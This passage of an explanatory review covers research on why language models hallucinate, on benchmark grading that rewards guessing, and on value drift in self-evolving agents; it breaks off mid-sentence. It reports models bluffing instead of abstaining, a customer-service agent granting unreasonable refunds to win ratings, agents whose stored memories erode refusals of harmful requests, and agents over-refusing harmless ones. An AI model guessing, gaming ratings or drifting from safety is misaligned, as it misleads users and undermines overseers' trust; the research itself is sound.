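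That budget depends on what the operator will pay for. In August 2026 OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), within 88 hours they had proved that the equations sometimes break down. The length of the question did not determine the amount of computation. A model with access to ordinary software can also write a short program to do the millions of steps. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models, or a model combined with other systems, can do more than one model alone.

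A model can admit that a task is beyond the budget instead of inventing an answer. Sikka and Sikka count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the task correctly, but they don't consider a model that admits it can't do the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that an experimental OpenAI model gave "no answer" to the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sikka and Sikka also cite an Apple study in which reasoning models stopped early on hard puzzles. According to The Decoder, Apple's researchers treated this as a failure, while a Spanish team thought the models had learned to stop when they could get no further.

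### Theorems and hardness assumptions

Some of these arguments would hold whatever researchers discover about algorithms. Others depend on the belief that no fast method exists, which may be wrong.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Every computable model errs on some computable truth | Diagonal proof, no extra assumption |
| Listing all two-letter strings of length n takes exponential time | Proved, because the answer has 2ⁿ entries |
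| Deciding statements of Presburger arithmetic (whole numbers with addition) takes doubly exponential time | Proved |
| More time lets a computer solve more problems | Time hierarchy theorem |
| Subset sum and Boolean satisfiability have no polynomial-time method | The assumption that P ≠ NP |
| Matrix multiplication takes n³ steps | The schoolbook method only, and faster ones exist |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which a computer-checked proof refuted in 2026 |

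P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One NP problem is satisfiability, in which the computer gets a logical formula and has to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Xu and colleagues mark which of their examples need the assumption that P ≠ NP.

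The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof that OpenAI verified in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the announcement in a blog post, "The Exponential Time Refutation". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, put the new algorithm's running time at roughly exp(n/√log n). Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor in California, thought about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

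The refutation doesn't affect the diagonal proof or the time hierarchy theorem. It doesn't settle P versus NP either, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential but still not polynomial, as Enter.co explains. For 1,000 variables, ignoring constants, the formula gives about e³⁸⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform. But the refutation does remove the premise of any argument that a model must fail on 3-SAT because the problem takes exponential time. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would show only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case, so a model could still solve the easy cases and decline the rest.

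### Retrieval and the "oracle escape"

The diagonal proof assumes that a model learns about the truth only from its training examples. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that also consults a database or other outside source. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) develop this exception into what they call an absolute escape. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. The paper models this as access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question perfectly.

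The preprint by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gives the full proof. They define the truth as whatever the oracle answers, so a model that passes on the oracle's answer unchanged is never wrong, by definition. In practice, a collection of documents can be incomplete or out of date, the search can return the wrong passage, and the model can misread the right one.

Retrieval is useful, but how useful depends on the quality of the source. Shi and colleagues asked a small model, Mistral-7B, about invented scientific facts, such as that the element "Aurorium" is a superconductor at room temperature. With retrieval from clean documents, it answered about 98.6 per cent correctly. When they corrupted 15 per cent of the data, the score dropped to 76.5 per cent. A version that also trained frequently requested facts into the model scored 96.5 per cent with clean data and 92.3 per cent with corrupted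 data.

The diagonal argument also extends to models that choose their outputs at random. For these models, the chance of error on the chosen question is at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. With a million possible outputs, that chance could be as low as one in a million.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) instead examines how a model combines the knowledge in its parts. Karpowicz pictures the parts as bidders in an auction, competing to shape the answer. Ideally, the parts would report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant part would contribute, the result would be no more confident than the parts justify, and the answer would be the best available. Karpowicz proves that these four properties can't all hold when a question makes the parts compete over a fact they share. The result is conditional,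 and Karpowicz stresses that it doesn't show that failure is inevitable for every model or every question. The proof establishes excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer as well as a false one.

### What survives, and what each side would build

Two existence claims are sound. No system that learns only from examples, and must eventually answer questions beyond them, can be right in every computable world. And any system with a fixed limit on computation must fail or decline some tasks that provably require more. Neither result gives an error rate for the questions people actually ask. Suzuki and colleagues derive an error rate of one half for a worst-case world with too little data. Their positive result shows that there is no minimum error rate above zero once there is enough good data.

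Those who stress the limits would rely on outside sources and narrow the tasks given to models. Xu and colleagues want programmed rules that constrain a model's output, and "fences", meaning a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with a language model. Wang and colleagues would give a system only tasks within its computing power, and have it decline or ask for a suitable tool when a question exceeds it. Karpowicz would check whether approved evidence supports each answer, but warns that a supported answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong. Bowen Xu wants systems to keep learning and to represent knowledge in ways that make their mistakes easier for people to understand.

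Suzuki and colleagues favor working on better data and algorithms, especially algorithms that use the structure of language. Their theorem's guarantee depends on training questions resembling the ones users ask, so developers also have reason to check that they do.

A hospital could use both approaches for a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. It could train the model on checked answers to questions nurses have asked, and measure the error rate on a fresh sample. It could also make the chatbot take every dose from a maintained reference, and refer the nurse to a pharmacist when the drug isn't listed.

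## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Most language models have been much less willing to decline a question than a chatbot that refers nurses to a pharmacist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

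They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, produces some false statements for statistical reasons, even if the text contains none. Developers could later train away most of the guessing, but most of the tests they use to compare models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Judging text and producing it

Kalai and colleagues compare producing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, which looks easier. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so anyone can use it to judge validity by accepting texts with a high probability and rejecting the rest. They prove that if this method judges validity poorly, the model must also produce errors.

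Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half the texts in the judging test come from the training distribution, which the theorem assumes is free of errors. The other half come from E, chosen at random. The model accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. If J is the share of the test that the model misjudges, and err is the probability that a text it produces is an error, then

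err ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

To see why, suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the texts in E. It gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of real, valid writing. A calibrated model produces texts it rejects about as often as they occur in real writing, so these make up about another tenth of its output. Nearly all of them must be errors, because valid texts are scarce compared with errors and each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. In this example, J is a tenth and the error rate is about a fifth.

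Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misjudges 10 per cent of the test and δ is 1 per cent, at least 18.7 per cent (20 − 0.3 − 1) of the birthdays it produces are wrong.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. The theorem requires only a much weaker form of calibration, measured by δ, the gap between how often the model produces texts it would accept and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has δ = 0. Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises a loss that is high when real text gets a low probability. If there were a gap, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together would reduce the loss, so successful training should close it.

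The theorem holds whatever causes the model's poor judgments, and some causes are easy to fix. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predict each word from the previous two. They can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so they get half of such sentences wrong. Models with a longer context don't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and correctly counts one.

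### Facts that appear only once

A stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that hasn't read the date can't work it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often a pretrained model will get arbitrary facts like this wrong.

Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The next butterfly then has about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data concern a birthday that appears nowhere else, about 20 per cent of those in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A calibrated model imitates that text, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays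 it produces will also be new. Since it can't tell which new dates are true, nearly all of them will be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extended this result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers (the smallest such number, if questions differ). With s at 20 per cent, m at 364 and N at 100 million, the bound is about 18 per cent minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 per cent, so the bound is useless. They also prove that, given enough data, a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so calibration alone doesn't force the error rate much above s.

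Unlike the diagonal proof, this result concerns the rate of hallucination, which depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine posts about what people ate for lunch, where perhaps half the facts appear only once. A calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so they see no statistical reason for a model to make up references, although invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store all the titles as well as everything else. There is also no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules that it can learn.

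The training text also helps explain why a pretrained model rarely says partway through an answer that it does not know. People who write "she was born on" nearly always go on to give a date. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off and say it has no idea if that never happens in its training documents.

### Which models must hallucinate

The bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. It holds for any architecture, but it constrains only models with a small δ. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating error-free training documents word for word, but it would then fail to match the distribution of text, which is the goal of pretraining.

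Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They counter broader claims, including one by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, with the example of a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what those two can handle, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Developers already reduce hallucination with further training, though this makes models somewhat less calibrated.

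The counterexample is valid, but few people would want to use that system. The system is also open to Bowen Xu's objection that a machine should work out some answers it hasn't stored. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a trade-off between accuracy and range. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A developer can therefore avoid errors by giving up range, and in practice has to decide how much to give up.

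What counts as a hallucination also depends on how a fact is defined. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the distribution of documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by defining errors separately, so a correct guess at an unseen birthday counts as valid. The difference is tiny for birthdays, since such a guess is right only once in 365 times. It would matter more for a model that drew sound new conclusions from what it had read.

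### Grading that makes guessing pay

Developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues think they have little incentive to, because of how benchmarks are graded. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including tests of graduate-level science and software repair, use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

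If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will rank higher on nearly all of these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few added tests designed to catch hallucinations would outweigh all the others.

They would instead change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence target, t. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

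p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues list this penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer should therefore abstain, because its expected score for guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6. The table gives expected scores for answering at three levels of confidence.

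| Confidence in the answer | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into each question, because a model can't adjust its caution to a hidden penalty. A single model could then get the best score at every target by answering only when its confidence meets that target. They call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check for it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different targets.

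The argument shows that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best strategy for a high score, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from such grading. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. Other parts of training could also contribute. For example, if human raters prefer confident answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback will encourage bluffing even if developers ignore leaderboards.

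OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini two points ahead, despite its making almost three times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives o4-mini a score of −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

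This comparison shows that a model can guess much less while losing very few correct answers. But the two models probably differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that a change in grading caused the improvement. A better test is to change the reward during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence with each answer, and penalised them when that confidence didn't match the result. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The models didn't learn to abstain, but a developer could withhold any answer whose stated confidence falls below a chosen level.

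### How often current models guess

One widely used test does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes this benchmark, which comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and tested the rest on leading models to make sure they were hard. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number. The models have no search or other tools, and are told to answer only when confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

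Another model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate is

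incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the last has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39 per cent of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the remaining questions, or about 49 of every 100 questions overall.

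In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a revised version that dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, by the start of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the best net score to 54, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

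These figures let us estimate how often each model is wrong. Fable 5.1 gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is its accuracy (68) minus its net score (46). Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, based on its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Argon's accuracy isn't among the top scores and its net score can't be above 46, so it must get fewer than half the questions right.

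| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50 | 2 to 4 | about half or more | 4% |

The figures for Fable 5.1 may include some answers from an older Claude model, because Anthropic's safeguards pass certain requests to one. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5 on its main index, and the company counted the older model's answers.

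All of these models are bounded agents, and none can look anything up during the test. Yet Fable 5.1 answers wrongly on more than two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, and Carbon on about one in nine. If finite knowledge fixed the rate of guessing, we would expect models with similar knowledge to guess about equally often. Most of the difference probably comes from training choices, although we can't tell from the scores which ones.

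A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declines to answer nearly every question will have a rate close to zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

### The price of caution

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.35. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45, compared with 2 for Fable 5.1. Someone looking for ideas to check might still prefer Fable 5.1, since checking would catch the wrong ones.

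The comparison also gives a rough idea of how many correct answers a model loses by declining questions. If the two models knew the same things, Carbon would be declining about 26 questions that Fable 5.1 attempts, and would have got roughly a third of them right if it had tried. In OpenAI's comparison, only about one in 25 of the extra guesses was right. Neither figure is precise, because the models in each pair don't know exactly the same things. A developer could measure the loss properly by making the same model answer every question, then comparing the results with those it gives when allowed to decline.

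Artificial Analysis has also made guessing less attractive on its main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 per cent. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results gains from an extra guess only if the guess is more than about 58 per cent likely to be right. A model with Fable 5.1's results would gain almost nothing even from correct guesses, because each one would raise its hallucination rate. There would be fewer questions that the model didn't get right, so its existing errors would make up a larger share of them.

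Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change, but it covers a small part of the index. Another 10 per cent comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. A developer who wants a higher score on the index still has a reason to train models to guess on HLE-Diamond and abstain on AA-Omniscience.

None of these rates carries over directly to everyday use. Artificial Analysis chose hard questions, so a model will usually make fewer errors on common ones. A biography, though, requires dozens of facts, any of which could be false, and the model can't simply answer or decline the request as a whole. Kalai and colleagues count a response with even one falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that measuring degrees of hallucination would be natural. Search helps with missing facts, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when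 a search finds nothing.

The AA-Omniscience results don't seem to come from developers training on the benchmark's questions, which can also raise scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the average difference between public and private net scores was only 0.2 points.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

To abstain well, a model must be able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and training after pretraining can damage this ability. Both Kalai papers reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability the model gave to an answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right. The match was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning.

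This is a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever someone asks for a stranger's birthday no longer matches its training text, so its δ may be large, but it is doing what a user would want. Kalai and Vempala's trade-off between calibration and hallucination therefore doesn't mean that a more truthful model must be a worse judge of its own answers. The GPT-4 result is more worrying, because it concerns the confidence the model would use to decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether an answer is right, which developers may be able to use even when the output probabilities are unreliable.

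Current models are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes work. Leaving out partial answers, about 7 per cent of the answers Carbon gives on AA-Omniscience are wrong, compared with about 24 per cent for Fable 5.1. A hospital that wanted 99 per cent of answers about doses to be right would set t at 0.99, so that one wrong answer loses as many points as 99 right answers gain. It would then have to test the chatbot on real dose questions to see whether the chatbot met that standard and how many questions it still answered.

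## Agents that change themselves

A hospital chatbot that passes its tests may change afterwards if it keeps learning, and Minai expects such learning to cause value drift. According to an older argument, a capable agent will keep its goals, because changing them would be a bad way to achieve them.

### Why a rational agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is to protect the utility function, the rule by which a system scores outcomes. For example, if an agent whose goal is to win chess games rewrote itself to prefer losing, it would win fewer games, so the change would be a mistake by its current goal. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions, but he also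 discussed exceptional cases in which a system would have reason to change its own.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics. At each step their agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy is the rule that picks the next action from the whole history so far, and its utility function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

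u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today, and the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

To model self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give every action a second part, which sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. They prove that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent, when estimating value, anticipates how a change would affect its later actions and scores the future with its current utility function.

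In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then, it gives using the bug a perfect score. If it uses its present function, it can predict that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it has no reason to use the bug.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation, meaning the agent always finds the action with the highest expected value. No bounded agent can do this in a complicated environment. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an agent that optimises almost perfectly would keep almost the same goals.

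### How a small error can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and made the agent imperfect in four ways:

- An ε-optimiser makes slightly bad decisions. The expected discounted value of its choice may fall short of the best possible by up to ε.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
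- An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to its next observation are wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent optimises perfectly, but its discount factor is too low.

Only the first kind can get worse over time by modifying itself. Suppose that by step t the agent has turned into something that will earn δ less, from then on, than its original policy would have earned. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. An ε-optimiser tolerates any loss of up to ε as seen from step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). It can't exceed the largest possible total, so the worst-case loss is

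min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound grows like this:

| Step | Worst-case loss, out of a possible 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 918 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 917 steps and then turns itself into a version that never does anything useful again. Discounted to step 1, all the reward it loses is worth slightly less than 0.01, so the agent counts as nearly perfect. If each step were a day, it would work well for two and a half years. With heavier discounting the collapse comes sooner, at about step 67 when γ is 0.9.

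The bound applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, so it also allows a large loss in a rare situation. An agent with the same ε and γ could choose a successor that fails completely from the second step onwards, as long as it fails only in a situation that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring.

An agent with slightly wrong values behaves differently. Suppose one action is really worth 1 point and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99 and always picks the worse one. It loses 0.02 points at every step, or 2 out of 100 in total, which is the most that an ε-misaligned agent can lose when ε is 0.01. It has no reason to turn into something worse, because it would reject any change that looked worse by its own nearly correct values. (Comparing this 2 with the 100 in the table needs some care, since ε is an error per step here and a total shortfall for the ε-optimiser.)

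Errors that don't grow can still be large from the start. With the same numbers, the upper bound on the ε-ignorant agent's loss is about 99.5 out of 100. In Tětek and colleagues' example, one action is safe and the other has a 2 per cent chance, each time, of ending all future utility. The agent thinks both carry a 1 per cent chance and keeps choosing the dangerous one, so it loses about two-thirds of the attainable total. Impatience can cause equally large losses. An agent with γ = 0.99 would rather have 69 steps of full utility and then nothing than 69 steps of nothing and then full utility forever. If the correct γ were 0.999, the second option would be worth 14 times as much as the first.

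Tětek and colleagues' result covers the worst case, in which an agent can rewrite itself without limit and no operator can correct it. They claim that some agents in this class can decline this fast, and they give a formula for how bad the worst one can be. They don't estimate how likely a given agent is to behave this way or predict that real agents will.

The result also depends on discounting, which is partly a design choice. Over a fixed period with no discounting, the same reasoning would keep the loss at ε, because a later loss would count in full from the start. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may need to discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. An agent's limits could then contribute to drift both by making its choices imperfect and by leading designers to use discounting.

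The theorem requires only that the first version of the agent be nearly perfect, as measured from step 1. If each new version also had to come within ε of the best possible value, measured from its own first step, the loss could never exceed ε. This is a good theoretical argument for testing every version, not just the first.

### Language-model agents that learn from experience

Researchers have started to test "self-evolving" agents, which keep learning after release. These agents may retrain their underlying model, store notes on past tasks, write tools for later use, or rearrange the steps they follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested all four kinds of change.

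Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those summaries in its context. In a second experiment, they used a program to search for a better way to organise several calls to Qwen2.5-72B on coding problems, and compared the first and last arrangements.

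| What changed | Refused harmful requests: before | After | Attacks that succeeded: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Arrangement of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The second arrangement produced three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

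Retraining reduced safety too. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had set themselves coding problems and trained on the results, and all became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps with two of the smaller models, safety declined gradually. A simulated customer-service agent changed much more suddenly. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was linking refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed.

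Some of these results are weaker evidence than others of how often agents drift by themselves. In a test of seven leading models, the researchers wrote the stored experiences by hand so that past success pointed towards a bad action. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the bad action in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memories. This shows that misleading memories can change behaviour, but the test didn't measure how often agents collect such memories. The tool experiments found unsafe behaviour in 65.5 per cent of trials on average, but much of it came from security flaws in code the agents had written, and such flaws can occur without any change in values.

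In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect their own experience from only harmless web and household tasks. All seven models became more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though their parameters did not change. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the success rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The increases on a second web benchmark were smaller, between about 2 and 7 percentage points.

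Zhao and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the change. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o kept adding to its memory, and its rate reached 51 per cent. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38 per cent, close to where it had started. Their explanation is that memories of harmless tasks are mostly about how to get things done and hardly ever about when to refuse. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

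Comparing an agent before and after learning doesn't show which failures the learning caused, since an agent's behavior also varies by chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Shao and colleagues' work, and pairs each learning agent with one that can't update itself. The agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, on sequences of tasks in which a habit that helps early on can do harm later.

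In their headline result, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the agents that couldn't learn failed none. This greatly overstates the usual difference, because the tasks came from an automatic search for ones on which the learning agent failed and its partner didn't. Across all the tasks the search tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the others 833 times (24 per cent). On 242 tasks, only the agent that couldn't learn failed. Self-updating made failure more common across all the tasks tried, but most of the 32 per cent failure rate would probably have been there without it.

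### What the experiments say about the theorem

None of these studies measures ε or γ, and the agents don't choose their successors by estimating long-term value. The researchers wrote the procedure that determines when to store a memory or retrain the model. "Self-modification" also means something different here. Everitt and colleagues say that ordinary learning algorithms don't modify their policy in the sense of their model, because one fixed rule can specify how the agent acts after every possible history. By the same reasoning, an agent that only adds to its memory is still following its original policy.

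The shape of the decline doesn't settle the matter either, because an upper bound on the worst case is compatible with all the patterns reported. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual fall in one experiment and a sudden collapse in another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off, though they report that safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

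The experiments are better evidence about a practical form of value drift, in which learning to complete tasks makes an agent less likely to refuse some of them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) similarly reports that initially aligned models became less aligned as they adapted to feedback. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the erosion of alignment through repeated self-training a structural consequence of unconstrained self-evolution rather than an accident of implementation. One reason it gives is that safety training can reduce reasoning performance, so selecting for performance tends to undo that training.

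That reason depends on what the process selects for, so a developer can change the incentive by also scoring each version on safety. The word "unconstrained" allows for this. Simple measures have already recovered some of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9 per cent of harmful requests, up from 54.4 per cent but still far below the original 99.4 per cent. These results fit the weakest meaning of "inherent", which is that current methods produce the failure by default.

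### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that lasting certification of safety by an algorithm is possible only for systems that have stopped changing. The paper treats a system as a computer program, and safety as a property P of the program's behaviour. A rule Φ turns each program into its successor. The central theorem assumes that:

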